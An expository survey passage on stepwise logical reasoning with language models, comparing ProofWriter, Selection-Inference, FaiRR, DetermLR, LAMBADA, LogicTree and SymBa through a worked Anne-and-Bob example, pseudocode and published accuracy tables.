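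Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) calculated how much training data reasoning one step at a time can save in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. They consider reasoning in which the next piece of text depends only on a short stretch before it, which they call the state. A model then has to learn only the transitions between states, not every chain of them.

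For example, take ten stages with five possible states each, where any state can lead to any state in the next stage. There are 5¹⁰ chains, or about 9.8 million, but only 9 × 25 = 225 transitions. Nadgir and colleagues prove that with E transitions and a random sample of training chains, E/ε chains are enough on average to include every transition needed for a share 1 − ε of all chains. In the example, 4,500 chains would be enough for 95% of the 9.8 million.

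In ProofWriter, the growing list of statements serves as the state, so the next conclusion depends on what is on the list, not on how it got there. The drawback is that a false conclusion also stays on the list, and later steps can build on it.

Nadgir and colleagues observed a similar weakness when they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve equations. A version that wrote out the current equation after every operation was more accurate than one that never did. But when they replaced operations at random with a probability of 0.3, the version that wrote out equations solved only 190 problems, while the other solved 428. The replacements did not change the correct answer, but the model tended to make a mistake in the new equation and carry it forward.

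A single continuous text can also have this step-by-step structure. Nadgir and colleagues limited two 2025 models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, to the question and the most recent part of their reasoning, which was less than a tenth of the reasoning's average length. Both models kept at least 90% of their accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) and at least 65% of their accuracy on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions).

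With either method, the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If each step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, five steps are all right 95% of the time and twenty steps 82% of the time. ProofWriter's single steps were reliable enough to keep this loss in accuracy small at depth 5. In *SCOPE* (2026), an extreme example of one-pass generation, a 135-million-parameter model predicted 96% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly on held-out examples, but none of its 218 complete test proofs passed the check.

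### What it costs to derive everything

The theories in the depth-5 set have between 5 and 21 consequences each, with an average of 9.8 in the closed-world version. Whatever the goal is, the iterative version needs one call for each consequence and another to return "None". *FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022) timed it at 1.01 hours on the depth-0 questions, which a lookup would have answered, and the same on the depth-4 questions.

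The input also grows with every conclusion. T5's default limit was 512 tokens, and a few ProofWriter problems reached it. A larger theory would need a way to choose which statements the model sees.

The model may also return "None" too early and miss a conclusion that the proof needs. This caused half of the 50 ProofWriter errors that Sanyal and colleagues examined.

Still, the iterative version usually finds every consequence. On the closed-world depth-5 theories, its list was exactly right 93.9% of the time, compared with 44.6% for a model that was trained on shallower theories and wrote the whole list in one pass.

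The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) divides single-model provers for formal mathematics into those that generate one step at a time and those that write whole proofs. Step-by-step provers can explore several continuations at each step, but the search takes a lot of computing power.

### Conclusions that borrow from the goal

Hiding the goal from the model makes it derive useless statements, but it also prevents the common mistake of writing a conclusion that leads toward the goal without following from the cited premises.

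Yang and colleagues give an example from EntailmentWriter. The goal was "The next new moon will occur on June 30", and the model cited two premises for one of its steps:

- A new moon is a kind of phase of the moon.
- A moon phase occurs 28 days after the last time it occurs.

EntailmentWriter generated the conclusion "The next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2." That gives June 30, as the goal requires, but neither premise mentions June. Yang and colleagues' system generated only the conclusion that the next new moon will occur 28 days after the last one, which follows from the premises.

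The missing information can also come from elsewhere in the input. Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from imperfect EntailmentWriter trees. In 47% of the faulty steps, the conclusion used information from the input that was not in the cited premises. In another 41%, the conclusion only repeated a premise.

Working in steps does not prevent this by itself, because a stepwise model that sees the goal can make the same mistake. The iterative ProofWriter never sees the goal, so it cannot copy from it, but it still reads the whole theory while it writes a conclusion. Sanyal and colleagues gave it the rule "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and the fact "Chris is blue", and it correctly concluded "Chris is quiet". When they added "Steve is blue", it cited the same rule and the same fact about Chris but concluded "Dave is quiet", although the theory did not mention Dave. Its proof accuracy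 was 88.4% on problems with names it had not seen in training, compared with 99.7% on ordinary test problems. The model chooses the premises and writes the conclusion in a single call, so nothing forces the conclusion to depend on the premises it cites.

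## Separating premise selection from inference

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, divided each step between two modules so that each conclusion would depend on the premises cited for it. The selector takes the theory and the goal as input and chooses the premises for one step. The inference module receives only those premises and writes what follows from them. It cannot copy from the goal or the unselected statements because neither is in its input.

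### The Selection-Inference algorithm

In the basic version, both modules are the same pretrained language model with different prompts, each containing five worked examples. The program runs this loop:

```
C = the given statements
repeat for a fixed number of steps:
    selection  = Select(C, goal)
    conclusion = Infer(selection)
    add conclusion to C
```

C is the context, which starts as the theory and grows by one statement per step. For the goal "Anne is quiet", a correct run takes two steps:

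| Step | Context | Selection | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1–F3, R1–R4 | R1, F1 | Anne is nice |
| 2 | the same seven statements and "Anne is nice" | R3, "Anne is nice", F2 | Anne is quiet |

In the first step, the inference module completes the text "Kind people are nice. We know that Anne is kind. Therefore", which does not mention being quiet.

The basic version has no stopping rule. For ProofWriter, Creswell and colleagues set the number of steps to the problem's depth, which someone with a new question would not know. Creswell and Shanahan later added one module that determines when to stop and another that compares alternative traces.

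### Keeping invented premises out

Creswell and colleagues tried the simplest selector, which writes its chosen statements freely, and it often produced statements that were not in the context. For the goal "Anne is quiet", such a selector could write "Kind people are quiet. We know that Anne is kind." The inference module would correctly conclude that Anne is quiet, and the proof would be a step shorter than any real one. The inference module cannot detect that the rule is invented, because it does not receive the context.

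Their first solution was to have the model score statements instead of writing them. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the text before it. The program takes every statement x in the context and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens as a continuation of the prompt:

```
score(x) = Σ log p(token | prompt, C, goal, selection so far, earlier tokens of x)
```

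Suppose R1 scores −3.0, R2 scores −3.4, R3 scores −4.1, and the other statements score lower. The program selects R1, adds it to the prompt, and scores the context again to choose a fact. The rule "Kind people are quiet" never gets a score because it is not on the list. For ProofWriter, the word "Therefore" is also a candidate, and choosing it ends the selection. The program allows at most two facts per rule.

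Scoring statements by the sum of their tokens' log-probabilities puts long statements at a disadvantage, since each extra token can only lower the total. In *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning* (2026), search agents choose from a fixed library of reasoning texts, and the algorithm includes each text's length and a normalization exponent to correct for this.

The second solution requires fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the task. The program labels each statement with a number, and the selector learns to output only the labels. With the facts as sentences 1 to 3 and the rules as sentences 4 to 7, the first selection for Anne is "sent 4. We know that sent 1." The program replaces the labels with the sentences and passes the result to the inference module. This is much faster than scoring every statement. EntailmentWriter and ProofWriter also cite premises by label, but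 they still have access to the rest of the input when they write the conclusion.

Both methods guarantee a connected trace, since every premise is either given or inferred earlier, but they do not guarantee that each step is valid. In a sample trace from the fine-tuned version, the selector chose the rule "If Erin is smart and Erin is rough then Erin is white" together with the facts that Erin is green and that Erin is rough. The inference module inferred that Erin is white, although the fact that she is smart was in neither the selection nor the theory. The conclusion happened to be true because the theory also contained the rule "Rough things are white."

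### Results from 2022

Creswell and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks. Five were ProofWriter sets of different depths. The other five came from bAbI, a collection of short stories and puzzles with questions such as where John is or which animal Emily is afraid of. The models belonged to Gopher, DeepMind's language model family of 2021. These were the average accuracies with five examples in the prompt:

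| Model | Answer only | Chain of thought | Selection-Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.94% | 41.32% | 58.75% |
| 280 billion parameters | 31.19% | 44.03% | not tested |

With the method, the small model outperformed a model forty times its size. The small model scored 100% on the bAbI deduction task, which requires a single inference from a fact such as "Emily is a cat" and a rule such as "Cats are afraid of wolves".

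The 2.94% score makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the model had to write the answer in exactly the expected words. When the same model only had to choose among given answers, it scored 57.31% without any reasoning steps. Selection-Inference still scored slightly higher, even though it had to write its answers.

The ProofWriter scores are also less impressive because of how the test was set up. It left out problems with the answer "unknown", and the program answered "true" if one of its conclusions matched the goal and "false" otherwise. As Creswell and Shanahan point out, ProofWriter also contains the negation of every goal, so a program that derived nothing would be right about half the time. Selection-Inference with prompts alone averaged 57.93% on these sets and was clearly ahead of the other methods only at depths 0 and 1.

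Fine-tuning both modules on single ProofWriter steps raised the average to 78.95%. Creswell and colleagues also fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model to write the whole proof at once. Its proofs overlapped less with the reference proofs. They contained most of the right steps, but often in the wrong order and with unnecessary or repeated steps.

### Why selection is harder

The selector was harder to train than the inference module. The inference module passed 99% accuracy after 300 training steps of 16 examples each. The selector trained for 40,000 steps over 50 hours and reached an accuracy of a little over 80% at most depths, but less on deeper problems. The selector's figure may be slightly too low, because it counts only exact matches with the reference. For Anne, choosing R2 and F2 would count as an error if the reference used R1 and F1.

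Creswell and colleagues attribute the difference to planning. An inference depends only on the two or three sentences in the selection, but a good early selection depends on what later steps will need. For the goal "Anne is quiet", the selector should start with R1 or R2, though neither mentions being quiet. R3 looks like the obvious choice because it is the only rule about being quiet, but it also requires Anne to be nice, which no fact states. If the selector starts with R3, the only facts it can add about Anne are that she is kind and that she is young. The inference module may then conclude that Anne is quiet, the same kind of mistake as in the trace about Erin.

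Choosing premises one at a time contributes to this problem. A theory of 25 statements, the largest size in RuleTaker, has 2,300 possible sets of three premises. Picking three premises in turn takes only about 75 scores. However, as Kazemi and colleagues point out, the selector cannot take back a bad first choice. They illustrate this with the goal "Anne is white" and five rules that all end in "white", including these two:

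- Cold, red people are white.
- Cold, round people are white.

The facts include "Anne is cold" and "Anne is round" but not "Anne is red". If the selector picks the first rule, no choice of facts can complete the step.

A larger model helps with selection but does not solve the problem. LAMBADA, a system by Kazemi and colleagues that works backward from the goal, has some modules that compare a goal with every fact or rule and others that look at a single rule. When they replaced the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model with a 62-billion-parameter one, accuracy fell substantially in the modules that compare many statements and stayed about the same in the others. Even with the largest model, choosing rules was the weakest part of the system.

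### FaiRR: choosing the rule before the facts

Two months before Selection-Inference, Sanyal and colleagues had published FaiRR, which divides each step among three separately trained models:

| Module | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Rule selector | goal, all facts, all rules | one rule, or a signal to stop |
| Fact selector | goal, the chosen rule, all facts | yes or no for each fact |
| Knowledge composer | the chosen rule and facts | a new conclusion |

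Each conclusion is added to the facts for later rounds. In the Anne example, the rule selector could choose R1, and the fact selector would then accept F1 and reject F2 and F3. The knowledge composer would write "Anne is nice". In the next round, the rule selector would choose R3, and the fact selector would accept "Anne is nice" and F2.

The two selectors are classifiers that do not generate text, so they cannot invent a premise. Choosing the rule first also makes the fact selector's task easier, because the rule shows how many conditions the facts must satisfy. Creswell and colleagues had to try several ways to make their selector stop after the right number of facts.

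On average, FaiRR was 3.5 times faster than the iterative ProofWriter, although it calls three models per step. Both selectors take the goal as input, so FaiRR can skip conclusions that aren't needed to prove it. Nearly all the conclusions it drew were part of the proof. The only module that generates text also has a very short input.

FaiRR also coped better with unfamiliar names. Sanyal and colleagues replaced words in the test theories with words that the models had not seen in training. "Subjects" are names and nouns such as "Charlie" or "the cat", and "attributes" are adjectives such as "blue". These are the shares of problems with a correct proof:

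| Replaced words | Iterative ProofWriter | FaiRR |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| Attributes | 97.4% | 95.6% |
| Both | 93.4% | 94.3% |

FaiRR's composer reads only the chosen rule and facts, so it has far fewer names to confuse. For adjectives, the restriction gave no advantage.

Separate modules also let developers find and retrain the one at fault. Retraining only the knowledge composer on theories with new subjects raised answer accuracy on those theories from 96.8% to 98.5%. Retraining only the rule selector raised it to 97.3%, and retraining only the fact selector made almost no difference. Most of the errors must therefore have come from wording the conclusions rather than choosing the premises.

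FaiRR was worse than the iterative ProofWriter on deep proofs. After training on proofs of depth up to 3, it found 68.1% of the proofs at depth 5, compared with 82.3% for ProofWriter. The rule selector tended to stop too early, which caused 40 of the 50 errors that Sanyal and colleagues examined. FaiRR has to select the conclusions the goal needs, while ProofWriter tries to derive every conclusion it can.

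FaiRR also requires someone to sort the theory into facts and rules beforehand, which is easy with ProofWriter's template sentences but not with ordinary prose. Creswell and Shanahan give an example that comes down to these three statements:

- Runways are one type of path that planes use.
- Every airport has runways.
- More paths in an area usually mean less congestion there.

The first statement could be a fact about runways or a rule that any runway is also a path. The example's first step combines it with the second statement to conclude that airport runways are paths for planes. Neither premise has the form "if this, then that", so FaiRR's rule selector would have no obvious rule to choose. Creswell and Shanahan's selector treats all three as statements and does not have to classify them as facts or rules.

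Less predictable wording causes difficulty even when the facts and rules are already sorted. On ParaRules, a set of theories that people had rewritten in more natural English, FaiRR did much worse than on the template sentences until its training included some rewritten theories. The iterative ProofWriter had the same problem and answered 62.13% of questions correctly.

### How selection fails

A selector that can only choose given statements can still choose two that imply nothing new together, such as "Rough people are big" and "Anne is kind." The inference module has to write something anyway, and its output is added to the context. The selector can also waste a step by choosing statements that lead to a correct but useless conclusion, such as "Bob is big" when the question is about Anne.

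The system can recover from a useless conclusion if it has steps left. One bAbI problem was to find the colour of Greg, a lion. In its first step, the system inferred that swans are often gray. In its second, it inferred that lions are often white, which was the information it needed.

The selector can also choose the same premises again. After the first step on Anne's problem, R1 and F1 are still in the context, and nothing in the algorithm prevents the selector from choosing them again. Kazemi and colleagues ran Selection-Inference with PaLM 540B for five steps on depth-5 ProofWriter problems and examined the problems it wrongly answered "unknown". The five conclusions were all different in only 29% of these problems and all the same in 7%, so repetition is not limited to small models. Creswell and colleagues had a similar problem at depth 2, where extra steps helped less than at depth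 1 because the selections did not vary enough.

The context grows with each step. If the theory has n statements, the selector chooses from n + k − 1 statements at step k, including all the useless and false conclusions so far. On depth-5 PrOntoQA problems that Selection-Inference failed to prove, Kazemi and colleagues found that later conclusions were less likely to belong to the correct proof than earlier ones. They attribute this to the larger number of statements to choose from. That may be part of the reason, but by the fifth selection the context has gained only four statements. The selector may also tend to continue in the wrong direction after one wrong step.

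Models that can write premises freely can also invent them. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) studied models that had to supply the premises for syllogisms, which are short arguments such as "All cats are animals, all animals are mortal, so all cats are mortal". The models sometimes added unnecessary premises, omitted needed ones or fabricated others. The fabrications often seemed to occur because the model built the wrong type of syllogism for the conclusion.

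### Cumulative Reasoning and DetermLR

Two systems from 2023 check each new conclusion before keeping it. The first, from *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), gives one language model three roles, each with its own prompt. A proposer suggests a new statement, a verifier accepts or rejects it, and a reporter decides when there is enough information to answer. Only accepted statements join the context. On Anne's problem, the verifier should accept "Anne is nice" and reject "Bob is quiet".

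The main division here is between proposing and checking, not between selection and inference. Cumulative Reasoning chooses some of its premises at random. Zhang and colleagues tested both features on 534 FOLIO problems with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time:

| | With verifier | Without verifier |
|---|---|---|
| With random choice of premises | 73.03% | 64.23% |
| Without random choice of premises | 68.73% | 67.23% |

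Random choice helped only in combination with the verifier. This makes sense because random choice produces more varied suggestions but also more bad ones, which the verifier can filter out. Without the verifier, the full method did slightly worse than ordinary chain of thought, which scored 64.61%.

With GPT-4, a stronger model, the advantage was small. Cumulative Reasoning answered 87.45% of the same problems correctly, compared with 85.02% for a majority vote over 16 chains of thought. After Zhang and colleagues removed 74 faulty problems, the scores were 98.04% and 96.09%, a difference of nine problems out of 460. Cumulative Reasoning's context still grows with every accepted statement, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions select only the most relevant earlier steps.

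Random choice of premises is what Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DetermLR*, set out to replace. DetermLR first divides the statements into two groups. Determinate premises are simple statements that bear directly on the goal, such as F1 and F2 for "Anne is quiet". Everything else is indeterminate, including all the rules. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The model scores how relevant each determinate premise is to the goal, and the program takes the best one as the primary premise.
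2. The model scores how well every other statement would combine with the primary premise, and the program keeps those above a threshold.
3. The model draws a conclusion from the chosen premises.
4. The model checks whether the conclusion follows, whether it helps with the goal, and whether it is new.

If the conclusion passes all three checks, it becomes a determinate premise. If it fails any of them, the program records the attempt so that later steps can avoid repeating it. Suppose F1 is the primary premise. R1 combines well with it and gives "Anne is nice", which passes. If the program chose R1 and F1 again in the next step, the check for new information should reject the result. "Bob is big" follows from F3 and R4 but should fail the check for usefulness.

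Sun and colleagues compared several methods, all using GPT-4. These are label accuracies:

| Method | ProofWriter, depth 5 | FOLIO | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 67.41% | 67.65% | 91.00% |
| Selection-Inference | 70.67% | 69.11% | 93.80% |
| LAMBADA | 72.00% | 70.10% | 95.60% |
| Cumulative Reasoning | 71.67% | 69.11% | 98.20% |
| DetermLR | 79.17% | 75.49% | 98.60% |

Selection-Inference was only about three points more accurate than chain of thought on ProofWriter, and it solved only three more of the 204 FOLIO problems. By 2023, separating selection from inference had done little for accuracy by itself. DetermLR's larger gain came from several additions. When Sun and colleagues replaced its scored premise selection with random selection, accuracy on ProofWriter fell from 79.17% to 72.32%. Removing the memory of earlier attempts lowered accuracy to 68.33%, so the memory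 mattered more than the method of choosing premises.

### Premise selection in recent theorem provers

In formal mathematics, premise selection has to search whole libraries of known results. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) describes a selector for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A hammer is a tool that passes a goal and some selected premises to automatic provers. The selector turns the goal and every available premise into vectors and retrieves the k premises whose vectors are closest in direction to the goal's. The best value of k was at least 16.

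The inference module of Selection-Inference works best with only the two or three premises needed for a single step. A hammer can handle many more, including some it does not need, but a missing premise may make the proof impossible. For a hammer, finding all the useful premises therefore matters more than excluding useless ones.

*Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) relaxes the separation further. Its prover works with Isabelle, another proof-checking system, and adds the selected premises to the language model's prompt as hints. The model may also use other premises, so a bad selection does not block the proof. But unlike in Selection-Inference, the selection does not show which premises a conclusion depends on. This is acceptable because Isabelle checks the resulting proof, whereas Selection-Inference has no checker for its English sentences.

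## Working forward from the facts or backward from the goal

FaiRR, Selection-Inference and the iterative ProofWriter all use forward chaining, which starts from the given facts and derives new statements until the goal appears. Backward chaining, which Prolog uses, starts from the goal and looks for rules that could prove it. Kazemi and colleagues built LAMBADA because they expected backward chaining to suit language models better, mainly by making selection easier.

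### Both directions on the same problem

The theory about Anne and Bob has seven statements, so a forward step could use any of 21 pairs or 35 triples. Only three of the pairs give a new conclusion: F1 with R1, F2 with R2, and F3 with R4. R3 is the only rule that needs a triple, and it can't apply until someone is known to be nice. After the first step adds "Anne is nice", there are 28 pairs and 56 triples. The triple that gives "Anne is quiet" is "Anne is nice", F2 and R3.

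A backward search compares the goal with the conclusions of the four rules. Only R3 ends in "quiet", so the search replaces the goal with two subgoals, "Anne is nice" and "Anne is young". The second subgoal is F2. R1 and R2 both end in "nice", and using R1 replaces the first subgoal with "Anne is kind", which is F1. The search can compare the current goal with one fact or rule at a time, so it never has to pick a combination of statements.

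### How LAMBADA works

LAMBADA is a conventional program that runs the backward search and calls a language model for four tasks:

- *Fact Check* looks for a fact that proves or contradicts the goal. The model first picks the most relevant fact and then decides whether it settles the goal. If it doesn't, the program removes that fact and the model tries once more. In a separate test, this module was 94% accurate with one try and nearly perfect with two.
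- *Rule Selection* finds the rules whose conclusions match the goal. The model extracts the conclusion of every rule, which it has to do only once per theory, and then compares the conclusions with the goal.
- *Goal Decomposition* turns the conditions of a rule into subgoals, such as "Anne is nice" and "Anne is young" for R3.
- *Sign Agreement* checks whether the goal and the rule's conclusion are both positive or both negative. For the goal "Bob is not big", R4 leads to the subgoal "Bob is rough", which F3 proves. R4 concludes "big" and the goal has "not big", so the program returns DISPROVED.

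The program combines them as follows:

```
prove(goal, depth):
    if a fact settles the goal: return PROVED or DISPROVED
    if depth = 0: return UNKNOWN
    for each rule that matches the goal, shortest first:
        subgoals = conditions of the rule
        if prove(s, depth − 1) = PROVED for every subgoal s:
            if the signs agree: return PROVED
            otherwise: return DISPROVED
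    return UNKNOWN
```

Short rules come first because they tend to have fewer conditions. If a rule fails, the program goes back and tries the next one, which Selection-Inference cannot do. With a depth limit of 2, the search for "Anne is quiet" runs like this:

```
Anne is quiet     [depth 2]  no fact; R3 matches
  Anne is nice    [depth 1]  no fact; R1 and R2 match; try R1
    Anne is kind  [depth 0]  F1: PROVED
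  Anne is nice               PROVED
  Anne is young   [depth 1]  F2: PROVED
Anne is quiet                PROVED
```

For "Bob is quiet", it has to try both rules about being nice:

```
Bob is quiet      [depth 2]  no fact; R3 matches
  Bob is nice     [depth 1]  no fact; R1 and R2 match; try R1
    Bob is kind   [depth 0]  no fact: UNKNOWN
                             try R2
    Bob is young  [depth 0]  no fact: UNKNOWN
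  Bob is nice                UNKNOWN
Bob is quiet                 UNKNOWN
```

The search stops because it has run out of rules to try. A higher limit would give the same answer, since no rule ends in "kind" or "young". The search also never derives "Bob is big", which has nothing to do with the question.

A depth limit that is too low produces a false "unknown". With a limit of 1, the first search would reach "Anne is nice" with no depth left and stop. LAMBADA's cache therefore records the depth allowed for each result. If the program proved a goal with a depth of 2, the proof also holds for any greater depth, and if it returned UNKNOWN, it would also do so with any smaller depth. The cache saves work whenever a subgoal comes up twice, as "Anne is young" would if the program tried R2 before R1.

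### LAMBADA's results in 2022

Kazemi and colleagues ran LAMBADA on PaLM 540B with a few worked examples in each prompt and no fine-tuning. On depth-5 ProofWriter problems, including those with the answer "unknown", it improved accuracy by 44% over chain of thought and 56% over Selection-Inference. These are relative gains, not percentage points. On depth-5 PrOntoQA problems, the relative gains were 37% and 113%. LAMBADA also did about as well when the researchers replaced the names, adjectives, verbs and rule templates in ProofWriter with ones that did not appear in the prompts.

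Chain of thought was much more competitive on the ProofWriter problems that had a definite answer. But in the 50-problem check described in the first section, most of its proofs were wrong, while most of LAMBADA's were correct. Chain of thought invented facts and rules, and it applied rules when only some of their conditions held.

The test problems contained patterns that could help a model guess the answer without working through a proof. In 9.2% of the problems that needed at least one step, the conclusion of some rule was identical to the goal. Of these problems, 98.9% had the answer "proved". Goals containing "not" were mostly disproved. LAMBADA can make little use of such patterns because none of its modules predicts the final answer from the whole problem.

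When LAMBADA answered "proved" or "disproved", it was usually right. It sometimes answered "unknown" when a proof existed, perhaps because Rule Selection, its weakest module, overlooked a rule.

### Whether backward search is better

Kazemi and colleagues concluded that backward chaining was the better choice, partly because Selection-Inference's later steps were less likely to belong to the correct proof and it often repeated conclusions. But those are problems with one forward system, and a program can prevent repetition by checking whether a conclusion is already on the list. LAMBADA also had other advantages, such as being able to go back and try another rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction. In Sun and colleagues' tests with GPT-4, LAMBADA beat Selection-Inference on ProofWriter by only about one point.

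Forward search can also avoid choosing among all pairs and triples. The system in *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) starts from one fact, finds the rules that have at least one condition met by that fact, and tries them one at a time. If a rule needs another fact, the system looks for it among the facts already given or derived.

For "Anne is quiet", LogicTree would start with F2, since it is about Anne and "young" appears in two rules. It would try R3 first because R3 ends in "quiet", but it would not find "Anne is nice" and would move on to R2. R2 gives "Anne is nice", so LogicTree would return to R3 and apply it using this new fact and F2. The goal still helps to decide which facts and rules to try first. On ProofWriter, this ordering cut the average number of steps from 47.0 to 23.5 and raised proof accuracy from 91.7% to 97.0%.

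He and Roy compared several systems using GPT-4o. They checked the proofs by hand and counted one as correct only if every step leading to the answer was valid:

| Method | Direction | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA-OOD | Average over five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference | forward | 68.0% | 91.5% | 70.4% |
| LAMBADA | backward | 86.7% | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| Tree of Thoughts | forward | 91.0% | 86.5% | 83.1% |
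| LogicTree | forward | 97.0% | 99.0% | 95.6% |

PrOntoQA-OOD is a later variant of PrOntoQA. Tree of Thoughts is a general method in which a model proposes several possible next steps and a program searches through them. Tree of Thoughts did slightly better than LAMBADA overall, even though it has to choose combinations of premises. LogicTree did much better than both. The forward systems differed more from each other than Tree of Thoughts did from LAMBADA, so the design of the search mattered more than its direction.

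In its individual steps on 100 ProofWriter problems, LAMBADA chose relevant premises more often than Tree of Thoughts but drew correct conclusions less often. He and Roy suggest that language models are better at forward inference because most of their training text goes from premises to conclusions. The 2019 survey *Neural-Symbolic Computing* had already described backward reasoning as considerably harder to achieve in neural networks.

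Kazemi and colleagues also used chain-of-thought prompting to have PaLM write its proofs backward, from the goal to the premises, without LAMBADA's program. Answer accuracy was similar in both directions, though forward reasoning did better on problems that included unknowns and backward reasoning did better on the rest. But among the depth-5 problems that the model answered correctly, the backward proofs were substantially worse. LAMBADA's success therefore depended on its program's record of subgoals and failed rules, which a model does not get from being told to reason backward.

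### Branching, loops and repeated work

Programs that reason over formulas use both directions. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) gives Prolog as an example of backward reasoning and database systems that compute and store derived tables as an example of forward reasoning. The faster direction depends on how the rules branch.

Suppose each property follows from any one of ten others but implies only one. A backward search from a goal at depth 5 could examine up to 111,110 subgoals (10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000), while a forward search from a single fact needs only five steps. If each property instead implies ten others and follows from only one, the numbers swap. PrOntoQA is closer to this second case, because its problems typically offer several paths, only one of which leads to the proof. This may partly explain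 why LAMBADA did so well on it.

Backward search can also loop. Suppose the theory has an additional rule, "Nice people are kind". To prove "Bob is nice", the search tries R1, which requires proving "Bob is kind", and the new rule then leads back to "Bob is nice". A forward search avoids this problem if it ignores conclusions already on its list. The pseudocode for backward chaining in *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017) omits loop detection for brevity, but a complete program needs it unless the program limits the search depth.

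LAMBADA stops searching a path when a subgoal repeats an earlier goal on that path, but it detects only exact repeats. In one depth-5 problem, a subgoal was the negation of the original goal, and LAMBADA kept searching below it although that could not help. The depth limit would eventually have stopped the search.

### SymBa: a solver that asks for missing statements

*SymBa* (Lee and Hwang, 2024) uses a symbolic solver to control the search. The solver runs Prolog's algorithm, extended to handle negation and arithmetic, and starts with an empty database. When it cannot prove a goal, it calls a language model to find a fact or rule in the text that might help and translate it into logic. A program then checks that the translation has valid syntax and unifies with the goal. If so, the program adds the statement to the database and the solver tries again.

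In the notation used for Prolog earlier, "Anne is quiet" could take four additions:

| Goal that fails | Statement the model finds | Addition to the database |
|---|---|---|
| `quiet(ANNE)` | R3 | `quiet(X) :- nice(X), young(X)` |
| `nice(ANNE)` | R1 | `nice(X) :- kind(X)` |
| `kind(ANNE)` | F1 | `kind(ANNE)` |
| `young(ANNE)` | F2 | `young(ANNE)` |

The solver can now complete the proof, and the model never has to translate F3 or R4. The solver also carries out the steps that LAMBADA leaves to a language model, such as breaking a rule into subgoals, so SymBa uses far fewer tokens.

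These are the answer accuracies with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. CLUTRR is the set of family puzzles from the earlier sections, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems:

| Test set | Chain of thought | LAMBADA | SymBa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 70.5% | 69.7% | 79.8% |
| ParaRules | 60.5% | 59.7% | 79.2% |
| PrOntoQA | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| CLUTRR | 84.5% | 73.8% | 84.3% |
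| GSM8K | 94.2% | 0% | 63.8% |

SymBa clearly beat chain of thought on ProofWriter and ParaRules. It had no advantage on PrOntoQA or CLUTRR, and it scored about 30 points lower on GSM8K.

### Two criticisms of LAMBADA

Lee and Hwang argue that LAMBADA omits essential parts of backward chaining, such as passing a variable's value from one subgoal to the next. Suppose the theory about Anne and Bob also had the rule "If someone is kind and rough, the house is noisy". LAMBADA could use Anne to prove "Someone is kind" and Bob to prove "Someone is rough", and conclude that the house is noisy. Prolog would try Anne for both conditions, find that she is not rough, and reject the proof.

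The criticism is correct, but the feature matters little on ProofWriter. When Lee and Hwang disabled it in SymBa, accuracy went from 79.8% to 80.5%. On CLUTRR, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 68.3%, because a family puzzle often requires the same unnamed relative to meet two conditions. On GSM8K, it fell from 63.8% to zero because the solver could no longer pass a calculated number up to the final answer, which also explains why LAMBADA scored zero there.

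The other criticism, from Lee and Hwang, is that LAMBADA's behaviour is undefined when a goal and a rule have opposite signs. That is too strong, because Sign Agreement handles the case of "Bob is not big", where the rule's conditions hold. But LAMBADA cannot prove a negative statement from the failure of a rule's conditions. Under the closed-world assumption, "Bob is not quiet" is true because nothing shows that he is nice or young, but LAMBADA would return UNKNOWN.

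However, UNKNOWN is the right answer under the open-world assumption, which Kazemi and colleagues used. Lee and Hwang tested LAMBADA on closed-world problems, for which it was not designed. Their 300 ProofWriter problems divide as follows:

| Problems | Number | LAMBADA | SymBa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with a negation | 97 | 4.7% | 72.2% |
| Proof without a negation | 76 | 73.2% | 59.6% |
| No proof or disproof | 127 | 98.2% | 97.4% |

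SymBa's entire advantage comes from the problems with negation. On the other provable problems, LAMBADA was 13.6 points ahead. SymBa's solver can only use rules that the model has found, and the model found only about 51% of the needed rules that applied to anyone, such as "If someone is red then they are round", compared with 92% of those about something specific.

LAMBADA's figures are also inconsistent. Its results on the three groups imply an overall accuracy of 61.6%, but Lee and Hwang report 69.7%. If the error is in the first group's figure, the correct value would be about 30%, still far below SymBa's.

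Lee and Hwang examined 30 correctly answered ProofWriter problems without negation for each system, and 90% of the proofs were correct for both SymBa and LAMBADA. On CLUTRR, all of SymBa's proofs were correct, compared with 13% of LAMBADA's.

Much of the benefit of a system like SymBa may come from using a solver, whether it works forward or backward. In tests of multi-step legal and mathematical reasoning, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *CPUNeSy* that moving the derivation from a language model to a fixed program accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. In SymBa, working backward also determines which statement the model looks for next.

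### Using both directions

A backward pass can reduce the work for a forward one. McGinness and Baumgartner describe a classical technique for this, the magic set transformation, which works backward from the goal to find the relevant facts and rules, then works forward with only those. For "Anne is quiet", the backward pass would keep F1, F2, R1, R2 and R3, so the forward pass would start with 10 pairs and 10 triples instead of 21 pairs and 35 triples.

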